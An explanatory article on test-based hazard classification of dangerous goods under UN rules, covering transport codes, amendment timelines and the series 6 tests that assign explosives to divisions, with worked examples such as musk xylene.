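# Test-Based Hazard Classification of Explosives and Dangerous Goods

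## What hazard classification is and who does it

Hazard classification means sorting dangerous goods into fixed groups according to the harm they can do. A drum of solvent, a pallet of fireworks and a crate of lithium batteries each need a class before anyone may ship them, and many chemicals need one before they go on sale. For dangers such as explosion and fire, the class often depends on a standard test, in which a laboratory follows a written procedure and compares the result with a set criterion.

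Three United Nations books contain most of the scheme, but they are not binding until a treaty or a national law adopts them. The Model Regulations, an annex to the *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (United Nations, 2019), contain the transport rules. The *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (United Nations, 2019) contains the test methods and the pass or fail criteria. The *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (United Nations, 2023) covers supply and the workplace as well as transport. Newer editions of all three have since come out. The UN highlighted changes in the 2025 Model Regulations in a notice reposted by IHMM (2025), a US body that certifies hazardous-materials professionals. Those changes concern matters such as hybrid batteries and samples of energetic material, not the basic scheme of classes.

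That scheme was created to solve a trade problem. In the early 1950s European and American rules differed markedly, sea transport had hardly any international rules, and one shipment could fall under several systems during its journey. On 15 April 1953 the UN's Economic and Social Council called for a committee of experts to group dangerous goods by the "character of risk". Five experts, from Britain, France, Sweden, the United States and India, agreed unanimously on the text of the United Nations' *Transport of Dangerous Goods* (1956). They noted that explosions in transport had "ravaged entire cities", but they also wanted rules that would allow trade in dangerous goods to continue. Their successors adopted the first version of the Manual in 1984. In 1999 the Council extended the committee's work to chemicals in general, and since 2001 a joint committee, with one sub-committee for transport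 and another for the GHS, has maintained all three books.

### What a class decides

Nearly every other transport rule depends on the class. HSE, the British safety regulator, tells road shippers that they can find every other requirement by working through one table, column by column, once the goods have the right class. The table is the European road version of the UN's Dangerous Goods List, in which each entry has a UN number.

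In a working paper from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, one table row lists batteries containing metallic sodium (UN 3292) under Division 4.3, the goods that give off flammable gas in contact with water. The same row requires a "Danger if wet" label, bars the batteries from passenger aircraft, and allows them on cargo aircraft under packing instruction 492 with no limit on the quantity per package. A shipper who starts from the wrong class will therefore probably get the packaging, the label and the aircraft wrong too.

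Labels also give cargo handlers a first guide to stowage and to which packages they must keep apart. Explosives also carry a compatibility group letter, which shows what may be transported or stored together. The Model Regulations have six explosive divisions and thirteen compatibility groups, but only 35 combinations are valid, each written as a code such as 1.1D or 1.4S. Group S is the least restricted because if something in the package goes off by accident, the effects stay inside unless fire has already damaged the packaging. Even then, they do not seriously hinder firefighters nearby.

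### Classes, divisions and degrees of danger

The Model Regulations have nine classes, some of them with divisions.

| Class | Goods | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explosives | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 2 | Gases | 2.1 flammable; 2.2 neither flammable nor toxic; 2.3 toxic |
| 3 | Flammable liquids | none |
| 4 | Flammable solids and related substances | 4.1 flammable solids, self-reactive substances and similar; 4.2 liable to spontaneous combustion; 4.3 emit flammable gas in contact with water |
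| 5 | Oxidizers and organic peroxides | 5.1 oxidizing substances; 5.2 organic peroxides |
| 6 | Toxic and infectious substances | 6.1 toxic; 6.2 infectious |
| 7 | Radioactive material | none |
| 8 | Corrosive substances | none |
| 9 | Miscellaneous, including environmentally hazardous substances | none |

The six explosive divisions describe how the goods behave if something goes wrong:

- Division 1.1 goods can mass-explode, meaning that almost the entire load goes up practically at once.
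- Division 1.2 goods throw out fragments but do not mass-explode.
- Division 1.3 goods burn, with strong radiant heat or with minor blast or fragments, and do not mass-explode.
- Division 1.4 goods present only a small hazard, which stays largely within the package.
- Division 1.5 substances can mass-explode, but they are so insensitive that an accidental start in normal transport is very unlikely.
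- Division 1.6 articles are extremely insensitive, and the hazard goes no further than the explosion of a single article.

These class and division numbers do not rank danger. The committee said so in a note in the 1956 recommendations, and the United Nations has kept that note for both classes and divisions. Among explosives, for example, a Division 1.5 load can explode all at once, while a Division 1.4 load mostly cannot hurt anyone outside the package.

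In transport, the packing group indicates how dangerous a substance is: I for high danger, II for medium and III for low. Packing groups apply to substances in most classes, but not to explosives, gases, radioactive material or manufactured articles. The corresponding grade in the GHS is the hazard category, and Category 1 is the most severe.

The two systems overlap only partly. Transport Class 4 corresponds to seven separate GHS hazard classes, and the GHS has no class for radioactive material. The GHS covers long-term health effects such as cancer, which the transport rules leave out because people who handle freight rarely have the kind of exposure that causes them. The scope of the GHS is also still growing, and slides from the United Nations (2025) on the eleventh edition list a new category for substances that contribute to global warming.

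### Hazard and risk

A hazard class describes the harm that goods can cause because of their properties. Risk is the likelihood of harm in actual use, so it also depends on exposure. The United Nations expresses this as hazard × exposure = risk. Petrol is equally flammable in a sealed can and an open tray, so its class is the same in both, although a fire is far more likely with the open tray.

Medicines illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. A drug regulator has decided that a prescribed dose carries an acceptable risk for the patient, and the leaflet in the packet conveys that judgement. Workers who make and move the same drug in bulk have no prescribed dose, and they may need the ordinary hazard information. The GHS leaves risk assessment, such as setting exposure limits, to national authorities. For transport, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains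 in *Classification, labelling and packaging in accordance with the model regulations* that hazard characteristics determine whether cargo counts as dangerous goods.

Hazard and risk are less clearly separated for explosives. Packaging often determines an explosive's division, so the classification applies to the explosive as packaged rather than to the substance alone. The definitions of Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 also refer explicitly to the probability of accidental initiation.

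### Ways to reach a class

The easiest way to classify goods is to look them up in the UN list. Acetone is UN 1090, for example, and its shipper takes the class and packing group from the list without testing anything. From most to least specific, the list contains entries for single substances, generic entries ("adhesives"), entries for a chemical family ("alcohols, not otherwise specified") and catch-all entries such as "flammable liquid, not otherwise specified". The shipper must use the most specific entry that fits. Governments and international organisations submit the data behind new entries, and the committee considers these data but does not formally endorse them. If a shipper's own tests reveal a hazard that the list omits, the national authority may approve a different description. The authority should then propose an amendment to the UN list, and withdraw its approval if the UN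 rejects the proposal.

Goods without a named entry may need a test, but sometimes a calculation is enough. The United Nations gives the example of a gas mixture containing 2% hydrogen, 6% methane, 27% argon and 65% helium. The classifier first converts the argon and helium into equivalent amounts of nitrogen, using factors of 0.55 and 0.9, and rescales the total to 100%. This gives 2.46% hydrogen and 7.37% methane. The classifier then divides each figure by the highest concentration at which that gas, mixed with nitrogen, will not burn in air, which is 5.5% for hydrogen and 8.7% for methane. The sum is 2.46/5.5 + 7.37/8.7 = 1.29. A mixture with a sum above 1 counts as flammable, so this one can be classified without a test.

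Articles can also be classified by analogy. An authority may waive the tests for compatibility group S if it already has results for a comparable article, and many fireworks get their division from a table of types based on the same idea.

Default assignments apply when there is no test result or when a rule overrides the result. A flammable gas that meets the criteria for Category 1A stays there unless the classifier has data to justify the less severe Category 1B. Aerosols with more than 1% flammable components go into Category 1 if they have not been through the flammability procedure. A shipper who sends a substance of uncertain class to a laboratory must choose a tentative class based on what is known about the substance, and use the most severe packing group available for the chosen entry. A classifier can also place an explosive in Division 1.1 without going through the assignment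 procedure.

These defaults tend to be the more severe categories. The GHS itself does not require testing, but a manufacturer who wants a milder category usually has to produce data to justify it.

### Who the classifier is

The Manual uses "classifier" for whoever assigns the class, because who does this varies by sector. In some sectors, only a competent authority (the responsible national body) or a designated test laboratory may do it. In others, manufacturers and suppliers classify their own products. Similarly, under the Model Regulations for transport, the competent authority classifies goods where the rules require it, and otherwise the consignor (the party sending the goods) may do so.

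An authority is usually understood to decide how explosives are classified, but the texts are less clear. An ICAO working group found that several provisions implied that a competent authority must conduct, approve or agree the classification, but only the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, the rulebook for sea transport, explicitly required this. Even where an authority decides, it relies on the applicant for much of the evidence. The applicant, who would gain from a mild class, must describe the explosive substances in the product and provide the results of all relevant tests.

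The United Nations cautions that the Manual is not a formula that will "unerringly lead to a proper classification". The UN assumes that the testing body is competent, and it lets authorities drop, vary or add tests where they have good reason.

### Goods with several hazards

Many flammable liquids are also corrosive or toxic. If the goods have no named entry, the classifier uses a precedence table in the Model Regulations to pick the primary class, and the other danger becomes a subsidiary hazard with its own label. The choice depends on the severity of each hazard as well as its type. For example, a flammable liquid in packing group III belongs in Class 8 if it is also corrosive at packing group II, but stays in Class 3 if it is corrosive only at packing group III. In either class, the goods are assigned the most stringent packing group that applies to any of their hazards.

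The table omits some hazards, including explosives, gases, organic peroxides and infectious substances, because they always take precedence. Radioactive material also takes precedence, except in certain packages with very small amounts. An older text of the US *Code of Federal Regulations* ranks classes in "descending order of hazard" for the same purpose, and an unlisted material generally takes the highest-ranked class that applies to it.

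The GHS has no rule of precedence. A chemical with four hazards simply has four classifications.

### From a test result to a class

Every test in the Manual has a code, such as 3 (a) (ii), and the same layout: an introduction, the apparatus, the procedure, the criteria for judging the result, and usually example results. The laboratory runs the procedure and marks the outcome "+" if the sample showed the tested behaviour to the degree the criterion specifies, or "-" if it did not. The mark determines the answer to a question in a flow chart, which leads either to another box or to a class.

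Spray cans make a good small example. The classifier begins with the contents:

1. A can with no more than 1% flammable components by mass and a heat of combustion below 20 kilojoules per gram goes into Category 3. One with at least 85% flammable components and at least 30 kilojoules per gram goes into Category 1. Neither needs a flame test.
2. The laboratory sprays the remaining cans towards a flame. If the spray ignites at a distance of 75 cm or more, the can is in Category 1.
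3. If it does not, a heat of combustion of 20 kilojoules per gram or more puts the can in Category 2. So does ignition at 15 cm or more.
4. Any can still without a category goes through an ignition test in an enclosed space, which separates Category 2 from Category 3.

Classifying health hazards usually requires judgment. Classifiers read dose-response curves and weigh animal studies against human cases, and two competent people may disagree. The United Nations describes the tests for physical hazards as generally more clear-cut, although one property may have several tests. The UN Manual of Tests and Criteria contains seven for sensitivity to impact, most of them from different countries. It recommends a German falling-weight test but accepts results from the other six. The stated aim is to have a single UN test, or combination of tests, for each property.

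The flow chart for explosives has two stages. In the first, test series 1 shows whether a substance has explosive properties, and series 2 shows whether it is too insensitive to count as an explosive. Series 3 and 4 show whether it is too unstable or too sensitive to transport. Goods that pass the first stage go on to series 5, 6 and 7, which determine their division.

The test series are numbered in the order in which the classifier assesses the results, not the order of the laboratory work. For a new substance not designed as an explosive, it is sensible to start with series 3, which needs only small samples and so puts staff at less risk. Such a substance can fail series 2 and still not be classed as an explosive, provided that it shows no hazardous effects when packaged and tested in series 6.

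## How UN recommendations become binding transport rules

The Model Regulations are only recommendations, so a shipper has to find the treaty or national law that applies them to a particular journey. Which law that is depends on the mode of transport, the countries on the route and the date.

### Finding the text that applies

Each mode of transport has its own code, so a shipper starts by splitting the journey into legs by mode. The numbers of parties below come from *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General, except the number for ADR, which comes from a later count in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

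| Leg | Code | Source of legal force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code | International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | 167 |
| Air | ICAO Technical Instructions | Convention on International Civil Aviation | 193 |
| Road, mainly in Europe | ADR | The ADR agreement itself | 55 |
| Rail, mainly in Europe | RID | Convention concerning International Carriage by Rail | 46 |
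| European inland waterways | ADN | The ADN agreement itself | 18 |
| Within the United States | Title 49 of the *Code of Federal Regulations* (49 CFR) | Federal statute | none |

The first five codes govern international journeys. National law governs any leg that stays inside one country, and that law may follow the international code or an older edition of the Model Regulations.

The shipper then checks which edition is valid on the day of travel, and whether any country on the route has its own variation. In ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 3 of the Technical Instructions* (2025), one column of the Dangerous Goods List contains codes for these national variations. The row for liquefied petroleum gas has five codes, for Australia, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands and the United States. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also publishes a rulebook, which is a recommended standard for its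 approximately 340 member airlines.

### What makes each code binding

Countries that join the sea and air conventions accept the codes attached to them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, amends the sea code through a resolution of its Maritime Safety Committee.

Under ADR, a government that does not object to an amendment is treated as agreeing to it. A party to the agreement must submit the amendments, as France did for the 2027 edition. The United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments by France to Annexes A and B* (2026), the formal notice to the other parties, sets out the rule. The amendments take effect for every party unless one third of the parties, or five if a third is more than five, object in writing within three months. ADR has 55 parties, so five objections are enough to block a change. ADN has the same rule.

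The European Union is not a party to ADR or ADN, but its Directive 2008/68/EC applies ADR, RID and ADN to transport within and between member states. A change to ADR therefore also changes EU law, which is why the European Commission asked the Council in September 2026 to set a common position for the member states before the deadline for objections.

In the United States, federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to keep domestic rules generally consistent with the latest international standards. It allows exceptions where a standard is unnecessary or unsafe, or where a stricter one is in the public interest. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) updates the rules through ordinary rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, and 49 CFR does not change until that rule takes effect.

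### One amendment, from paper to law

The UN experts work in two-year cycles. In December 2024, they changed the entries for solid chlorophenols, which are chemicals used in disinfectants and pesticides. The dangerous goods list had a single entry for them, UN 2020, in Division 6.1 (toxic) and packing group III. Some chlorophenols are corrosive, so the experts added two entries in Class 8, packing group II. UN 3561 is for solids that are both corrosive and toxic, and UN 3562 is for those that are only corrosive.

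A change like this begins as a paper to the Sub-Committee from a government or an observer organisation, often an industry association. Not all papers win support. In a 2025 debate on how to label electric vehicles, described by IHMM, a battery industry group argued that the need to identify the hazard outweighed any confusion. The chairman found no support for the paper, and Sweden offered to submit a revised text. The workload is also heavy, with 46 working documents and 84 informal ones at the July 2026 session, according to the *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) by Americase, a packaging company.

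The December 2024 amendments followed this timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 to 3 December 2024 | The Sub-Committee debates papers over four sessions |
| 6 December 2024 | The full Committee adopts the amendments |
| April and October 2025 | ICAO's dangerous goods experts review drafts for the air rules |
| 28 May 2025 | The Secretary-General sends the Economic and Social Council a report with a draft resolution |
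| By the end of 2025 | The UN publishes the 24th revised edition |
| November 2025 and May 2026 | The European road working party approves the ADR text |
| 30 January 2026 | The ADN committee decides on the waterway text |
| 28 May 2026 | The rail experts adopt the RID text |
| 1 July 2026 | The UN notifies the ADR and ADN parties |
| 1 October 2026 | The period for objections ends |
| 1 January 2027 | Start date for ADR, RID, ADN and the 2027–2028 air edition; ships may begin using the new sea code |
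| 1 January 2028 | The new sea code becomes compulsory |

The Council's resolution does not bind anyone either. In the draft, the Council asks the Secretary-General to publish the new edition and "invites" governments to take it into account. The recommendations gain legal force only later, through separate decisions by separate bodies. The rail text, for example, comes from OTIF (2026), the intergovernmental rail organisation. The sea text is amendment 43-26 of the IMDG Code. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary from a ship classification society, gives the amendment's two start dates.

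The cycles overlap. The Sub-Committee scheduled its final session on the 25th edition for 23 November to 1 December 2026, a month before the 24th edition's changes take effect in any of these codes.

### When two editions are valid at once

The sea code has the longest overlap between old and new amendments. According to IMO's *IMDG Code Amendment Cycle 2025-2034*, shippers may use either the old or the new amendment in odd-numbered years, and only one applies in even-numbered years. Throughout 2025, for example, shippers could use amendment 41-22 or its successor, 42-24.

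For road transport, the old and new editions overlap for about six months. The 2025 edition of ADR was usable from 1 January and mandatory from 1 July, according to *ADR 2025 amendments and changes* (2025) from the HSA, the Irish safety regulator. The air rules have no general overlap, so the 2025–2026 edition was mandatory from its first day.

Equipment gets a much longer transition period because a tank or gas cylinder lasts for decades. UNECE (2024), the UN's economic commission for Europe, drafted an ADR measure covering portable tanks built before 2027 to the rules in force until the end of 2024. Under ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 6 of the Technical Instructions* (2025), manufacturers may keep making one type of welded steel cylinder to a 2008 standard until the end of 2030.

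In the United States, the old and new rules overlap because the government agrees not to enforce the old ones against shippers who adopt the new ones early. On 9 December 2024, PHMSA announced that federal agencies would take no action against shippers who followed the new edition of the air rules or amendment 42-24 to the sea rules while PHMSA's own rulemaking was under way. The announcement also covers the road and rail parts of a journey if the packages have the new marks or labels and the right emergency information.

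### Where codes depart from the UN text

Charcoal can heat up by itself and catch fire, so it may belong in Division 4.2. Under the UN rule for self-heating substances, which ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 2 of the Technical Instructions* (2025) reproduces, a substance must not be classified in Division 4.2 if a 100 mm cube of it gives a negative result in an oven test at 140°C. Since amendment 42-24, however, the IMDG Code, which governs sea transport, no longer lets shippers use this test to exempt charcoal made from wood, coconut shell and similar materials. Shippers must also let the charcoal weather for 14 days.

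PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2026), a proposed rule, gives IMO's reasons. Charcoal had caught fire on several ships. Many producers make it in scattered piles without standard conditions, and a single consignment often combines charcoal from several producers. The test may therefore be accurate for the sample cube in the oven but a poor guide to the rest of the load.

PHMSA declined to follow IMO, so the test would remain acceptable under American law. PHMSA knew of no domestic incidents, thought unpackaged bulk shipments to or from the United States were unlikely, and did not want to burden makers of barbecue charcoal. Its case is plausible for small retail bags of a uniform product, but the lack of domestic incidents does not resolve IMO's point about mixed loads. An American exporter shipping charcoal by sea will probably have to follow the sea code anyway.

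PHMSA also declined to adopt a UN rule from the 23rd edition that requires hazard marks and labels on a battery-powered vehicle if its packaging hides it completely. PHMSA wanted to evaluate the rule further because it would put new labels on boxed lawn mowers, scooters and wheelchairs. ICAO's equivalent provision for air transport covers seven more UN numbers, so when the UN reworded its version in 2024, ICAO's secretariat asked, "Does it make sense to revise Technical Instructions?"

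Other differences persist only because regulators have not yet dealt with them. The UN definition of an aerosol includes a can that contains only gas, while the American definition requires the gas to expel a liquid, paste or powder. Two trade associations raised the mismatch, and PHMSA acknowledged it in *Hazardous Materials* (2024), the final rule that adopted the 22nd edition. The agency left the definition unchanged because the original proposal had not mentioned it and the public had had no chance to comment.

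### A drum of chlorophenols in February 2027

Suppose a German company sells 25 kg drums of a solid chlorophenol that is both toxic and corrosive. In February 2027 it sends some by lorry to Antwerp, some by ship to Singapore and some by passenger aircraft to Jakarta.

For road transport, the company can use the 2027 edition of ADR. If the transition follows the 2025 pattern, it can also use the 2025 edition until the end of June. For sea transport, it can use either amendment 42-24 or amendment 43-26. It could therefore send the drums as far as Singapore under the old entry, UN 2020, with a toxic label.

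For the flight, however, only the 2027–2028 edition is valid. The goods are now UN 3561, with corrosive and toxic labels, and ICAO's draft limits each package to 15 kg on a passenger aircraft, compared with 100 kg for UN 2020. The company would have to repack the goods in Singapore or find a cargo aircraft, for which the limit is 50 kg.

The simplest solution is to use the new entry from the start and pack the chemical in 15 kg drums in Germany. This is possible because the road and sea codes already accept the new entry during the transition year.

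That solution could fail for a ship going to New York. PHMSA's promise not to enforce covers sea amendment 42-24 but not 43-26, and its 2026 proposal covers only the 23rd edition, which does not contain UN 3561. Unless PHMSA has issued a newer notice, the company would do better to keep the old entry and amendment 42-24 for that voyage.

### Uniformity and delay

The main transport codes adopt new editions of the UN recommendations together. On 1 January 2025, the 23rd edition became usable at sea and took effect in the air rules and the European land codes, so one classification could cover a whole international route. PHMSA expects such alignment to prevent delays and give emergency crews consistent information. It estimated the net savings from its 2024 update at $6.3 million to $14.7 million a year, which is modest for the whole United States.

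The December 2024 amendments take almost 25 months to reach the road, rail and air codes, and almost 37 to become compulsory at sea. Some of this delay is deliberate, because ADR allows the Secretary-General to time a change so that similar changes to other agreements take effect on the same day.

National law can add years. The United Nations report gives these examples for domestic transport:

- Zambia's standards follow the 17th edition, from 2011. So does the agreement of the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, which Paraguay brought into national law only in November 2024.
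- Colombia follows the 19th edition.
- South Korea follows the 19th edition for road and the 20th for sea.
- Canada follows the 22nd edition and is working on the 23rd.
- Australia made the 23rd edition compulsory for road and rail in October 2025.

The range of editions is wider than the 17th to 23rd that the Secretary-General describes. Two Chinese national standards on the same list refer to the 16th edition, though China is now revising them. China's 2024 road rules refer to the 23rd but include only the parts that seemed most relevant to Chinese roads.

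The Secretary-General writes that these gaps are "still causing problems in international trade", especially where a journey combines several modes. They can also affect safety when an amendment corrects an underestimated hazard. The rules classified tetramethylammonium hydroxide, a chemical used in making computer chips, as a corrosive. New incidents and test data showed that it is also toxic, and its classification changed in international standards. PHMSA proposed the same correction in February 2026, more than a year after the 23rd edition took effect in the air rules.

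The delay within the UN cycle seems justified because it lets the codes change together. The national delays are harder to defend because they undo much of the uniformity the cycle is meant to produce. Some national delays have practical causes. Several Arabic-speaking parties to ADR told the UN that the lack of a harmonised Arabic text discourages other countries from joining. The draft resolution notes "relatively poor" participation by experts from developing countries, and India, Mexico and Morocco, all full members of the transport sub-committee, took no part in its work in 2023 and 2024.

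## Assigning an explosive to a division

The first stage of the UN flow chart for explosives screens out substances that do not count as explosives or are too dangerous to transport. The second stage assigns a division, which mostly depends on what a package of the explosive does in a fire, or when something inside the package goes off. Using the results of test series 6, the classifier answers four questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

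1. Does the load mass-explode? If so, it belongs in Division 1.1.
2. Is the main hazard dangerous projections, such as flying fragments? If so, Division 1.2.
3. Is the main hazard radiant heat or violent burning, without dangerous blast or projections? If so, Division 1.3.
4. Would the hazard hinder firefighters in the immediate vicinity? If so, Division 1.4, in a compatibility group other than S.

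Four "no" answers lead either to Division 1.4, group S, or to exclusion from Class 1, depending partly on the product's purpose. A substance stays in Class 1 if it is made for an explosive or pyrotechnic effect and is otherwise excluded. A device made for such an effect can also be excluded, but only if it produces no projection, fire, smoke, heat or loud noise outside itself. Some articles also need test 6(d) before they can enter group S.

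### One package, then a stack

For test 6(a), the laboratory stands a single package, packed as for shipment, on a 3 mm steel plate and surrounds it with containers of earth or sand. This layer must be at least 0.5 m thick in every direction, or 1 m if the package is larger than 0.15 m³. The laboratory then sets off the contents from inside, using a detonator for substances meant to detonate and an igniter for those meant to burn. For a substance not intended as an explosive, it tries the detonator first and then the igniter. If the package contains articles, such as cartridges, the laboratory sets off one near the centre.

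A crater, damage to the plate, a measured blast or scattered sand is evidence of a mass explosion, which makes the product a candidate for Division 1.1. The laboratory runs the test three times unless an earlier trial is decisive. Small physical differences can change the result. In the United Nations' example results, a porous gun propellant exploded in a 60-litre drum, while a non-porous propellant of the same general type did not.

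Test 6(b) shows whether an explosion spreads from one package to the next. The laboratory builds a stack with a total volume of 0.15 m³, covers it with at least 1 m of sand and sets off a package near the centre. If the contents of more than one package explode practically at once, the product goes into Division 1.1. As evidence of this, the crater must be "appreciably larger" than the one a single package makes. The criterion gives no figure for "appreciably", so this part of the classification depends on judgement. If three trials leave the answer unclear, the laboratory should run more.

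### The bonfire

Most of the numerical criteria that separate the divisions come from Test 6(c). The laboratory puts the packages on a metal grid, usually over a wood fire, and keeps the fire burning at about 800°C for at least 30 minutes. Three aluminium screens, each 2 m square and 2 mm thick, stand on three sides at a distance of 4 m. The test uses three packages if each has a volume of 0.05 m³ or more. For smaller packages, HSE's *Explosives*, a guidance page on running the test, gives the number needed as 0.15 divided by the package volume in cubic metres, rounded up. A product in 0.02 m³ boxes needs eight boxes.

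HSE recommends turning the boxes so that any projections hit the screens. It advises against diesel fires because black smoke can hide what happens from the video, which is part of the evidence. Wind above 6 m/s may carry away so much heat that some items never react. The laboratory may then have to destroy the leftover items where they lie and repeat the test.

The classifier compares the results with these criteria, starting at the top:

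| Result of the bonfire | Classification |
|---|---|
| A substantial proportion of the explosive goes off together | Division 1.1 |
| A hole in any screen, or a metal fragment with more than 20 joules of energy | Division 1.2 |
| A fireball or jet of flame reaching beyond a screen, a burning fragment thrown more than 15 m, or a burning time under 35 seconds for 100 kg | Division 1.3 |
| A fireball or jet of flame reaching more than 1 m beyond the fire, a burning fragment thrown more than 5 m, a dent deeper than 4 mm in a screen, a metal fragment with more than 8 joules, or a burning time under 330 seconds for 100 kg | Division 1.4, not group S |
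| None of these | Division 1.4, group S, or not an explosive |

A product that punches a hole in a screen and also produces a large fireball therefore goes into Division 1.2.

The laboratory weighs a fragment, measures how far it travelled and looks up the corresponding energy, so it doesn't need to measure the fragment's speed. For a 100 g piece of metal, 20 joules corresponds to 35.6 m and 8 joules to 16.2 m. A piece of that mass landing 25 m away therefore has between 8 and 20 joules, which indicates Division 1.4.

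The burning-time limits are based on radiant heat. The heat flux at distance R is 0.33E/(4πR²T), where E is the total energy in the explosive and T is the burning time. For 100 kg of a substance that releases 12,500 joules per gram over 35 seconds, this gives about 4 kilowatts per square metre at 15 m. A burning time of 330 seconds gives about the same flux at 5 m. The time limit depends on the substance's energy, so a substance that releases 8,372 joules per gram has to burn in under 23.4 seconds to meet the Division 1.3 criterion. For articles and low-energy substances, the laboratory can measure the heat directly instead.

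These limits are from the seventh edition of the Manual. A cross-reference in the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2022) indicates that the bonfire instructions have new paragraph numbers in the eighth edition, so a classifier should use the current text.

### When one result makes another test unnecessary

Laboratories normally run the three tests in alphabetical order, but they can often leave one out:

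- They can skip 6(a) for articles shipped without packaging, or if the package contains only one article.
- They can skip the detonator version of 6(a) if the substance did not carry a detonation in series 1, and the igniter version if it burned slowly or not at all in the ignition test of series 2.
- They can skip 6(b) if every 6(a) trial left the outside of the package undamaged, or if the contents exploded too feebly to set off a neighbour.
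- They can skip 6(c) if virtually the whole stack exploded at once in 6(b), because the product is then in Division 1.1 anyway.

The Manual's worked example for the explosive hexanitrostilbene follows the shortest of these routes. One 50 kg drum detonated in test 6(a) and the explosion spread through three drums in test 6(b), so the bonfire test was unnecessary.

A competent authority can also waive all of series 6 if other results or existing information point unambiguously to one division. Otherwise, a classifier who varies the tests in series 5, 6 or 7 must be ready to justify the change internationally.

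### Why Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 need more proof

Candidates for Division 1.5 go through series 5 instead. A substance must pass three types of test:

- A detonator fires in a cardboard tube of the substance. The substance fails if the steel plate underneath tears, or if a lead cylinder used in place of the plate shortens by 3.2 mm or more.
- The laboratory ignites the substance in a closed steel pipe to see whether burning turns into detonation.
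- Packages with a total volume of at least 0.15 m³ burn in a large fire, and the substance fails if it explodes.

Failing a single test rules out Division 1.5. A sample's condition can matter as much as its composition. In the detonator test, one blasting explosive passed untreated but failed after two cycles of heating and cooling, so explosives likely to be exposed to high temperatures in use may need the same heating and cooling before the test.

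Division 1.6 is only for articles, and series 7 has eleven types of test for it. Six of them examine the explosive substance, including its response to shock, a 12.7 mm bullet, fire and slow heating. In the slow-heating test, the oven warms from 40°C to 365°C at 3.3°C an hour, which takes about four days. The other five types examine the complete article, and one of them shows whether a detonating article sets off the one next to it. A single positive result excludes the article from the division. The standard is hard to meet, since only one of the seven explosives in the Manual's example results for the shock test passed.

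The United Nations does not state why these divisions need more tests than Division 1.1, but there are two good reasons. First, assigning too mild a division is worse than assigning one that is too severe, because a fire crew may come too close, whereas the shipper would only pay for unnecessary precautions. Second, the low probability of accidental initiation that defines Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 is difficult to prove with a few trials. If three identical trials pass without an explosion, the true explosion rate under those conditions could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. More trials would help, and the severe test conditions also help, because an explosive that survives a detonator or a bullet will probably survive a rough journey.

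Series 6 largely avoids the second difficulty because the laboratory starts the explosion or fire on purpose. Its results describe what happens after an accident begins but provide little information on how often accidents occur.

### Division 1.1 without a test

A company can skip these second-stage tests by declaring its product to be in Division 1.1. The product must still be stable enough to transport, because even Division 1.1 excludes unstable explosives.

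An untested explosive therefore receives, by default, the most severe of the ordinary classifications. The US Department of Defense (1998) used the same default in its procedures for ammunition. Laboratory samples that had not undergone the required tests were shipped as Division 1.1, with a limit of 2.3 kg per shipment. Old munitions that bomb-disposal staff could not identify were also treated as Division 1.1, even if their original classification had been less severe.

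### Musk xylene from start to finish

Musk xylene is a synthetic fragrance ingredient with three nitro groups, like TNT. Nobody makes it as an explosive, but the United Nations uses it as a worked example because its early test results look alarming.

In the series 1 shock test of musk xylene, the 40 cm steel tube around the sample broke up along its entire length, so the substance could carry a detonation. In the Koenen test, the laboratory heats a sample in a steel tube with a small vent hole. The wider the hole at which the tube still bursts, the more violently the substance reacts to heating. Musk xylene burst the tube with a 5 mm hole, compared with 3 mm for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket propellant. Musk xylene did not ignite in the ignition test, but one positive result in series 1 is enough to show explosive properties.

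In the milder series 2 tests, musk xylene did not detonate under the weaker shock and again did not ignite. The Koenen result was still positive, however, so the substance was not too insensitive to count as an explosive. It then passed series 3, so it was provisionally accepted as an explosive.

The next tests used full packages:

1. A detonator inside a 50 kg fibreboard drum caused only local decomposition around the detonator.
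2. An igniter in the same kind of drum also had only a local effect. The laboratory could have skipped this trial because the substance had not ignited in series 2.
3. With no effect outside the drum, the stack test was unnecessary.
4. Three 50 kg drums in the bonfire burned slowly with black smoke.

The answer to all four questions was therefore "no", which excluded musk xylene from Class 1 because it is not made for its explosive effect. If a company had designed the same powder as an explosive, the same results would have put it in Division 1.4, group S. ADR Tool's *ADR goods calculator* lists musk xylene for road transport as UN 2956, Division 4.1, packing group III.

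Classifications of musk xylene differ. The Japanese government, in NITE's *musk xylene; 5-tert-butyl-2,4,6-trinitro-m-xylene*, follows the UN result and does not classify it as an explosive. *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, from the EU chemicals agency (ECHA), lists a notified classification of explosive, Division 1.1. Packaging may explain the difference. Musk xylene did not explode when tested in a 50 kg drum, but it still has the explosive properties found in test series 1. The transport result is therefore a poor guide for a factory that empties the drums into a large vessel. According to DHI's *GHS rev. 9 changes criteria for explosives*, the GHS changed its criteria in 2021 to better cover explosives outside their transport configuration.

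American transport rules, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, allow no more than 50 kg of musk xylene in a fibreboard box with a single inner bag, the same mass as in the test drums. So a shipper cannot use the drum results to justify a much larger box, although the limit does not restrict how many boxes travel together.

### From a few packages to a full container

A 20-foot shipping container holds about 33 m³, roughly 220 times the 0.15 m³ stack in test 6(b). The tests partly make up for this difference in several ways. The sand confines the explosion somewhat as surrounding cargo would, and the laboratory must arrange the packages to produce the most severe result. If a substantial proportion of the sample explodes in the bonfire, the classifier must assume that the whole load would explode together.

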